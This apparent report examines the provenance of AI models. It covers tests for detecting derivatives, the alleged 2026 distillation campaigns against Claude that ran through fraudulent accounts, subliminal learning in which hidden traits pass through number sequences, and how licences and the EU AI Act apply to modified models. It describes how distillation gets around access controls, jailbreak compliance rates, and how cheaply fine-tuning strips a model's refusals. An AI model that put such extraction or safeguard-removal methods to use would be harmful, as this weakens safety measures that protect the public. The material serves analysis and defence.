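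Few accusers other than the parent model's developer could run any of these tests, because the tests require the order of the parent's training data and most developers keep that data private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The accused also needs to know that the record is genuine. A dishonest accuser could measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each text and then invent an order that fits. So the record is much stronger evidence if the developer can prove that it existed before the suspect model did.

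### Searching for derivatives among thousands of models

Tests that work well on a single suspect can be misleading when used to search a whole website. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models derive from a particular parent, and a test flags 85% of derivatives and 2% of the other models. It will flag about 8.5 derivatives and about 20 of the 990 unrelated models (0.02 × 990), so about 70% of the models it flags will be unrelated.

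| Derivatives among 1,000 models | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 70% |
| 100 | 85 | 18 | 17% |
| 700 | 595 | 6 | 1% |

A provenance test's precision falls when derivatives are rarer among the models tested, as a sepsis alarm's does in hospitals where sepsis is rare. Nikolić and colleagues' precision of 90% to 95% may therefore be lower on other sets of models. In the larger of their two sets, 383 of 531 models were derivatives of another model in the set, a much higher share than a company would find if it searched for copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues' newer test detects 87.8% of derivatives with a 1% false alarm rate, but if only 10 models in 1,000 were derivatives, about 53% of the models it flagged would not be.

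A second test can remove most false accusations, but two tests that both compare answers may both give a false match for a model trained on similar data. Comparing weights is a better follow-up, because shared data alone doesn't put hidden units in the same order. If the suspect model is hosted, the accuser may need a court or a neutral examiner to get access to its weights.

An innocent developer can also defend itself with its training records. Developers normally save a model's weights at intervals during training, so they can show an examiner a series that starts from random numbers and gradually improves. The examiner can compare an early set with the claimed parent, because a model that started from someone else's should resemble it most near the beginning of training.

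### Several ancestors, and which came first

Many models have more than one ancestor, because someone fine-tuned a model that was itself a derivative or merged two models. Tests that name only the most similar candidate will miss the other ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces a set of likely ancestors instead.

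Their method measures how far the target model's answers are from those of each candidate. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally distant, by shuffling the candidates' scores on each prompt 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. If the closest candidate passes this test, the method moves it into the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes.

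Qiu and colleagues tested this on Hugging Face models with up to 3 billion weights. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. They also prove that, with enough prompts, the chance that the set includes every true ancestor reaches a level the user chooses, such as 95%.

The guarantee depends on ancestors being measurably closer to the target than other models are, and the Pythia example shows this isn't always true. Unrelated candidates are also never exactly the same distance from the target, so with a very large number of prompts, the method might find small differences among them and keep adding unrelated models to the set. Qiu and colleagues suggest using the method to narrow down the candidates before a more expensive check.

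Similarity alone can't show which of two models came first, because it is the same in both directions. Release dates often settle the question, but developers may train a model long before they publish it. The order matters when someone falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a claimant who obtains a close relative of that model, such as its grandparent, and presents it as the parent.

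They propose that a trusted examiner should receive the weights of both models, along with the weights from which the claimed parent began its training. If θ₀ stands for those starting weights, θₚ for the claimed parent's final weights and θ_c for the child's, the examiner builds a third model with the weights

θ₀ + θₚ − θ_c.

This third model represents what changed between parent and child. The examiner gives all three models the same test inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. If the claim is true, the parent's list should be close to the sum of the other two. Unlike a plain similarity score, the result changes if parent and child are swapped.

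Shang and colleagues describe the match as necessary for descent, so failing the test rules a model out as the child, but passing doesn't prove descent. The method also relies on the starting weights being genuine. Shang and colleagues assume that a model-sharing platform keeps these weights where a false claimant can't alter them.

Training order could in principle also show which of two related models was made from the other. Both should carry traces of the order of the parent's training data, but only the child should carry traces of the order of the fine-tuning data. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try this, and the fine-tuning set may often be too small to detect such a faint signal.

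### Model cards and signatures

Provenance tests matter partly because model cards don't reliably declare where models came from. Cisco points out that often nobody checks whether a model described as trained from scratch is a modified copy of someone else's. Companies that fine-tune downloaded models also often fail to record what they changed.

Provenance tests can reveal innocent errors in a model's documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights had almost certainly been trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, not the deduplicated version listed in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

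Chang and colleagues suggest a fuller record, called a model bill of materials. It would list the parent weights, the main datasets, any merges, the models that generated training text or scored answers, and everyone who can still update the finished model. Readers would still have to trust the publisher to fill it in truthfully, but it would cover influences that comparing weights cannot detect, such as Qwen-generated text in the training data of a model that NVIDIA built from its own weights.

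Cryptographic signing makes part of the record verifiable. The publisher computes a hash, a short code that depends on every number in the model's files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. This protects a user who downloads a well-known model from an unfamiliar website, if the user knows which public key belongs to the developer. The signature doesn't show that the signer trained the model, that the model card is accurate or that the model is safe. A company that has copied a rival's weights can sign the copy with its own key, and the signature will be valid.

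Any fine-tuning or quantisation changes the hash, so the parent's signature doesn't cover a derivative. The derivative's publisher can sign a new statement that lists the parent's hash and the changes made. For quantisation, an examiner may be able to confirm the statement by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing the hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, so the examiner would probably have to use Zhu and colleagues' test to compare the weights instead. But a publisher that wants to hide the parent can leave it out of the statement.

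Hashes can also make a later accusation more credible. Before releasing a model, a developer could hash its training order and have a trusted third party timestamp the hash, which would keep the data private. In a dispute, the developer could show the order to an examiner, who would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the record to fit the suspect model.

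## Copying a model through its answers: the Claude distillation campaigns

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a rival can try it on a hosted model whose weights never leave the developer's computers. It also leaves little evidence for an examiner to find, because a student that started from its own random weights shares no hidden units with its teacher. In 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. Most of what is known about these campaigns comes from the accusers and US security agencies, and outsiders have not been able to check their records.

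### What the companies alleged

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026, citing "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" (quoted in TechYes, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three laboratories had had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

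In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. In a letter seen by Reuters, it alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
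|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| MiniMax | No figure | No figure |
| SenseTime | No figure | No figure |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories by activity. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to about 250,000.

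The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. If the June letter counted everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks. That would be about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba's use of Claude rose sharply after the accusation, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

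In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. If so, anyone who ran a provenance test on Moonshot's hosted service during that period may have been testing Claude.

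### The evidence and the replies

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

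Anthropic has published its conclusions and some sample prompts, but not the underlying records. Its September report lists internet domains and a network address from a dating-app fraud that other companies can look up in their own logs, but it lists nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. The evidence it describes also shows more clearly who sent the requests than what they did with the answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but an outsider cannot tell how it reached that conclusion.

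Three US agencies published similar accusations on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names StepFun and five companies that are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies may have relied partly on US AI companies' records, so this overlap may be weaker evidence for Anthropic's accusations than an independent investigation would be.

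Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes the smaller gpt-oss model, which Moonshot could have run on its own computers without a fraudulent account, because OpenAI gives away the weights.

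Reuters found more independent evidence that Chinese developers use American models to train their own. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the work. They support the claim that the practice is widespread, but not the specific claims about fraudulent accounts.

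The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who said the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

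In response to the agencies, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says it distils its own models, but it objects to the lack of permission and the false accounts.

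Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages, mostly without asking the writers. The New York Times sued OpenAI over this in 2023. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

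This history makes it awkward for either company to argue that training on someone else's output is wrong in itself, but Anthropic's complaint about false identities doesn't depend on that argument. Fortune (2026) presented the February dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

### What answers can teach

A file of weights contains everything the model has learned, including things nobody has thought to ask about, whereas a student model learns only from the answers someone collected. In the simplest method, the student trains on those answers the same way a model trains on ordinary text during pre-training.

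Text contains much less information than the teacher's scores would. If the teacher gives "but" a probability of 60% and "so" 40% at some point in an answer, a single answer shows only one of the two words. Estimating the 60% to within about three percentage points would take around 1,000 answers that reached the same point. The student's training data rarely includes the same point twice, so the student has to learn from patterns that recur across many different answers.

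Distillation therefore works best for behaviour that shows up in nearly every answer, such as how to break a programming task into steps or when to use a search tool. It works less well for rare facts, or for behaviour in situations the collector didn't sample. The campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, tool use and logical reasoning. Their operators also tried to obtain the working that Claude writes before its final answer, since a student model can learn more from a solution that includes the steps.

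A teacher model can also grade a student's work. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A student trained this way can learn to do things the teacher wouldn't normally do. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

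Distillation doesn't replace the student model's own training. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

### How much the answers contributed

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic says more cautiously that their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither set of disclosures measures how much distillation contributed across China's AI sector.

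MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a small amount of data compared with what is used in pre-training, but a large amount compared with what is used in post-training. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who thinks a model's ability comes mostly from pre-training would see this as a minor addition. But post-training uses far less data. Perplexity changed R1's answers on about 300 topics with 40,000 prompts, and 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to alter GPT-4o's general behaviour.

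Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores, model sizes or amounts of data. This makes the effect on DeepSeek's models hard to estimate. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported in February might have taught a model to lay out its reasoning more clearly, but they are less likely to account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do. The 12.1 million it reported for two weeks in July could have had a larger effect, but only on models that DeepSeek finished afterwards.

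The best test would be to train a model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the two versions. Only the accused laboratories could do this with their own data, and even they might find it hard to separate the effect of distillation from the effects of their own reinforcement learning and the examples they pay people to write. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a congressional investigation also raised concerns about American data-labelling companies that supply Chinese developers. Work bought from these companies may account for some of the skill that looks copied from American models.

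The agencies also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They are right that the price of a training run is a poor guide to what it cost to develop the model, and that applies to any developer that buys or borrows part of its training data.

### Whether the safeguards are lost

In February Anthropic said that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. By September it was saying that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". This is certainly true of the filters that check requests and answers on Anthropic's computers, which are separate programs that a student model never receives.

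Refusals are different because they are answers, so a student can learn them from the collected exchanges. If those include many cases where Claude declines to help with a weapon, the student can learn to decline too. A laboratory that collects only solutions to programming problems will get no such examples, and training on those solutions may weaken whatever refusals the student already had, as fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does. The laboratory can add its own refusal training afterwards. DeepSeek evidently knew how to train a model to refuse, since R1 reliably refused to discuss Tiananmen.

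Published tests show weak safeguards in at least one accused laboratory's model. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported on R1-0528, a version of R1 from May 2025. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%.

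The gap is large, but it doesn't show that distillation was the cause. The testers had no version of R1 trained without answers from American models, and DeepSeek may have put less effort into refusal training. The agency also belongs to a government in dispute with China over AI. For the models in Anthropic's September report, a fair test would compare a student's refusals before and after training on Claude's answers, but no one has published such a comparison.

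Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. This is plausible, because someone who gets better at solving problems in general will probably get better at solving dangerous ones. But the claim needs a published experiment with a control, such as a student trained on the same number of exchanges from a weaker teacher. If the finding holds up, it matters more than the previous claim, because filtering dangerous subjects out of a hosted model's answers would not stop distillation from spreading dangerous abilities.

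### A trait that passed through lists of numbers

Developers who distil their own models face a different problem, since the student model may pick up traits that the training text doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a preference for cats and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on those numbers, and it started to prefer cats too.

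Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest, without the system prompt. To measure the effect, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each.

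Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student shared a parent model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start from the same weights θ, and fine-tuning has given the teacher its trait by changing them to θ + δ. For a given prompt, let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights change the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the training program reduces the squared difference between them, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

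δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step either moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait or has no effect in that direction. A student with a different parent has a different J, and nothing guarantees that imitating the teacher's numbers will move it towards the trait. The calculation covers a single step, and it applies only loosely to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, but it shows how text about one subject can carry a change in another.

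Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The researchers trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

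The result is only partly reassuring, because developers make many derivatives with LoRA, and a fault that appears only with LoRA can still spread widely. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies there. The trait is also harder to find because it depends on the prompt. A tester who used Qwen's default prompt would have concluded that the student liked wolves less than the original did.

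### Why reading the training data may not help

Subliminal learning weakens one of the main methods of quality control, reading the training examples and removing the bad ones. A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing from a list of numbers. The trait is in small shifts in how often the teacher picks certain digits, so no single example looks wrong. The same would apply to a more harmful trait.

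Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others that locates the signal in "divergent tokens", where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits. Leaving these tokens out of the training eliminated the effect. This is a useful test of the explanation but would be a poor general remedy, because in ordinary distillation the developer wants the student to learn from the places where the teacher differs from it.

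It is safer to use a teacher from another family, or to make sure the teacher has no unwanted traits before it generates data. The developer should also test the finished student on varied prompts, as with any fine-tuned model. The problem is less relevant to the alleged campaigns against Claude, because no one has shown that Claude and the accused laboratories' models share a parent. A hidden trait would be more likely to spread within one company, when an older version of a model generates training data for its successor. It could also spread among the many public derivatives of a popular open-weight model.

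### How companies are responding

Anthropic's first defence is to control who has an account. It can require users who show signs of abuse to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and it shares technical information with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. When several companies each see only part of a laboratory's activity, combining their records may make it obvious.

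It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. This affects every user, including those who want to read the full reasoning to check an answer.

The agencies recommend going further and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A company could also switch a suspect to a weaker model without saying so, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But some suspects will be innocent. If a company has 100,000 legitimate business customers and its classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, 500 will pay for a model they are not getting, and they may never find out why their results got worse. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, altered answers would also have reached people who did not know they were using Claude. Blocking suspects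 openly would at least give innocent customers the chance to complain.

### What the US government has done

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, don't cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Reuters, by contrast, suggests that distillation could make the controls less effective by letting Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. Both effects are possible, and which matters more depends on how much the answers from American models contributed to the Chinese ones. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced further chip restrictions.

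The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. In July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no commitments. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions were "on the table", along with additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The recommendations in the September advisory are not legally binding.

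Congress had at least two bills to consider. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) and pursue Entity List sanctions against the laboratories. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies defend themselves. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China issued a joint report calling for more sharing of threat information and for penalties on illicit extraction.

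Penalties may deter future campaigns, but they can't undo a completed one, especially if the laboratory has published the student's weights. The congressional investigation found that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, had built its main model on one of Moonshot's. If Moonshot's model got some of its skill from Claude, Anysphere's may have inherited some of that skill, and neither Anthropic nor Anysphere has a practical way to measure how much.

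## Who answers for a modified model: the Llama licence, the EU AI Act and deletion orders

When a modified model does harm, the blame could fall on the company that trained the original model, the one that retrained it or the one that put it into a product. Developers try to settle this in advance through licences. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have defined which developers must document their models and manage the risks, and those definitions determine whether someone who only fine-tunes a model counts as a developer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models built on data they should not have used.

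### What Meta requires of a Llama derivative

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice, display "Built with Llama" on a website or in the documentation, and start the new model's name with "Llama".

The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. A company may distil Llama into a model of quite different design, but it must put "Llama" at the front of the name. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the changes between the two licences, one of which dropped the version number from the required name. A derivative's name therefore no longer has to show which version of Llama it came from, although its owner would need to know that if Meta found a fault in one version.

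The Llama licence incorporates an acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as fraud and weapons development. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also banned deliberately removing safety measures, so someone who removes a model's refusals probably breaks the licence even if nobody misuses the result. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

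Meta sets no standard for the data that goes into a derivative or for how its maker tests it. The maker doesn't have to tell Meta that the derivative exists or record what changed. Meta supplies the model "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. If a third party sues Meta over what a user did with the model, the user must cover Meta's costs.

Between Meta and the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner bears nearly all the risk, but the licence binds only those who accept it. A patient harmed by a fine-tuned medical chatbot never agreed to Meta's terms and can sue whichever company the law allows.

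If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as its own model and documentation. A fine-tuned model consists largely of Meta's weights with small changes, so Meta could argue that the user must delete that too. The user could reply that the deletion clause doesn't mention derivatives and that another clause gives the user ownership of them.

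### How many derivatives there are, and what happens to the terms

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories. That ratio implies about 32,000 Llama repositories. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Users added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

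These figures are probably too low, because they depend on uploaders naming the parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. Their tool, which compares samples of the weights, is one way to identify the missing parents.

Many popular models have no use policy for a derivative to inherit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, including Llama's, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

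A parent model's restrictions often disappear from its derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. A change isn't necessarily a breach, since anyone may add restrictions to a model under a permissive licence, but the changes were mostly from Gemma, Llama and non-commercial licences to more permissive ones. Gemma's terms require people to pass on the agreement with any derivative, yet when the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions.

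Derivative models also have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that suggests a program generated them.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence fields empty. Of the licence sequences they could trace from parent to derivative, 34.8% were incompatible, most often because the derivative allowed commercial use and its parent did not. They then trained a classifier to guess the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags, and the incompatible share rose only to 36.8%. The classifier guessed about 79% of licences correctly, so the second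 figure is rough, but it does not suggest that licence conflicts are much more common among unlabelled models.

Licences are dropped more often when a model goes into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on GitHub. It grouped together licences written specially for AI models, such as Llama's. Of the steps from a model under such a licence to an application, only 4.2% kept a licence of that kind and 77.9% ended in a permissive one. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that restricts its use. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence. An earlier study by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different sample and found that only 0.4%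 of such steps kept the licence.

Neither figure measures how often licences are violated. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels rather than legal obligations, and an application's label normally describes its own code. A programmer who publishes MIT-licensed code that downloads Llama from Hugging Face when it runs has not distributed any weights, and may not have broken any rule about passing on terms. The comparison of parent models with derivatives is better evidence, because someone who uploads a fully fine-tuned or quantised model does distribute altered weights. The 2026 sample also covers only popular models that declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare it.

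Carelessness probably explains more of this than deliberate evasion. The 2025 study's program for checking licence conflicts and suggesting alternatives found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example of how easily a restriction gets lost. The developers of some Kurdish speech models had fine-tuned F5-TTS, whose code has an MIT licence but whose weights are for non-commercial use only. Their model card doesn't mention the restriction, so a company that read only the card could build a product on the models in good faith.

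Licences are rarely enforced, but enforcing one doesn't always require a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's president. Staff cited a clause in the licence of an underlying project, saying that people were clearly using the model for political purposes.

### Whether the weights are anyone's property

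A copyright licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, so it has little force if copyright doesn't cover the weights. American copyright law protects works with a human author. Engineers choose the data, the design and the training settings, but a program calculates the weights. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely not copyrightable. Developers could answer that choosing and arranging training examples takes enough creativity for copyright to cover the weights. Henderson and Lemley also noted that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce them.

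Whether copyright covers the weights matters most for people who get a model second-hand. Suppose Anna accepts Meta's licence, fine-tunes Llama and publishes the result under an MIT licence, and Ben downloads it. If copyright applies, Ben needs Meta's permission whatever Anna told him, and Meta can act against him directly. If it doesn't, Meta may have to rely on its contract with Anna. It could sue her for failing to pass on the terms, but Ben would argue that he never agreed to any. Laufer and colleagues' sample alone contains 48,000 changed licences, so many people may be in Ben's position.

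Meta's right to the name "Llama" rests on trademark law, so Meta can object to misuse of the name even if it has no rights in the model's weights.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, regardless of who owns the weights. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and offers it on the European market. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

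The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

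Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the line is at

(3.8 × 10²⁵) / 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations.

Full fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a large amount for most companies, takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations,

which is about 5,000 times less. To cross the line, a company would have to train the model on some 5.2 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $20 million by the rate used earlier for Llama's original training.

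If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. For the largest models, keeping the figure secret can therefore lower the threshold. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and published the number, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁶. If it kept the number secret and nobody could estimate it, the threshold would drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 30 times lower, and some modifiers would take on duties they would have avoided had the number been published.

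A modifier that does pass the threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and manage the risk itself.

### Why the Commission chose computation, and what it misses

The Commission expects that anyone who uses this much computation will have changed the model substantially and trained it on a lot of new data, in ways that the original provider could not have foreseen. It made the threshold relative so that the rule would treat models of different sizes equally, since training on the same text takes ten times the computation in a model with ten times as many weights. A company can also easily calculate the computation from its plans, so it can tell beforehand whether it will cross the threshold, without running any tests.

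The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It calls the rule primarily forward-looking and says it may change its approach as the technology and market develop.

The rule's weakness is that a change in behaviour can take very little computation. Perplexity removed DeepSeek-R1's political refusals with 40,000 prompts, which comes to 80 million tokens if each example was 2,000 tokens long. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Perplexity would have needed about 60,000 times as much text to reach the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore biological knowledge to their filtered models, and they would have needed about 600 times as many. Someone who removes the refusals from a dangerous model and publishes the weights will almost never become a provider under this test.

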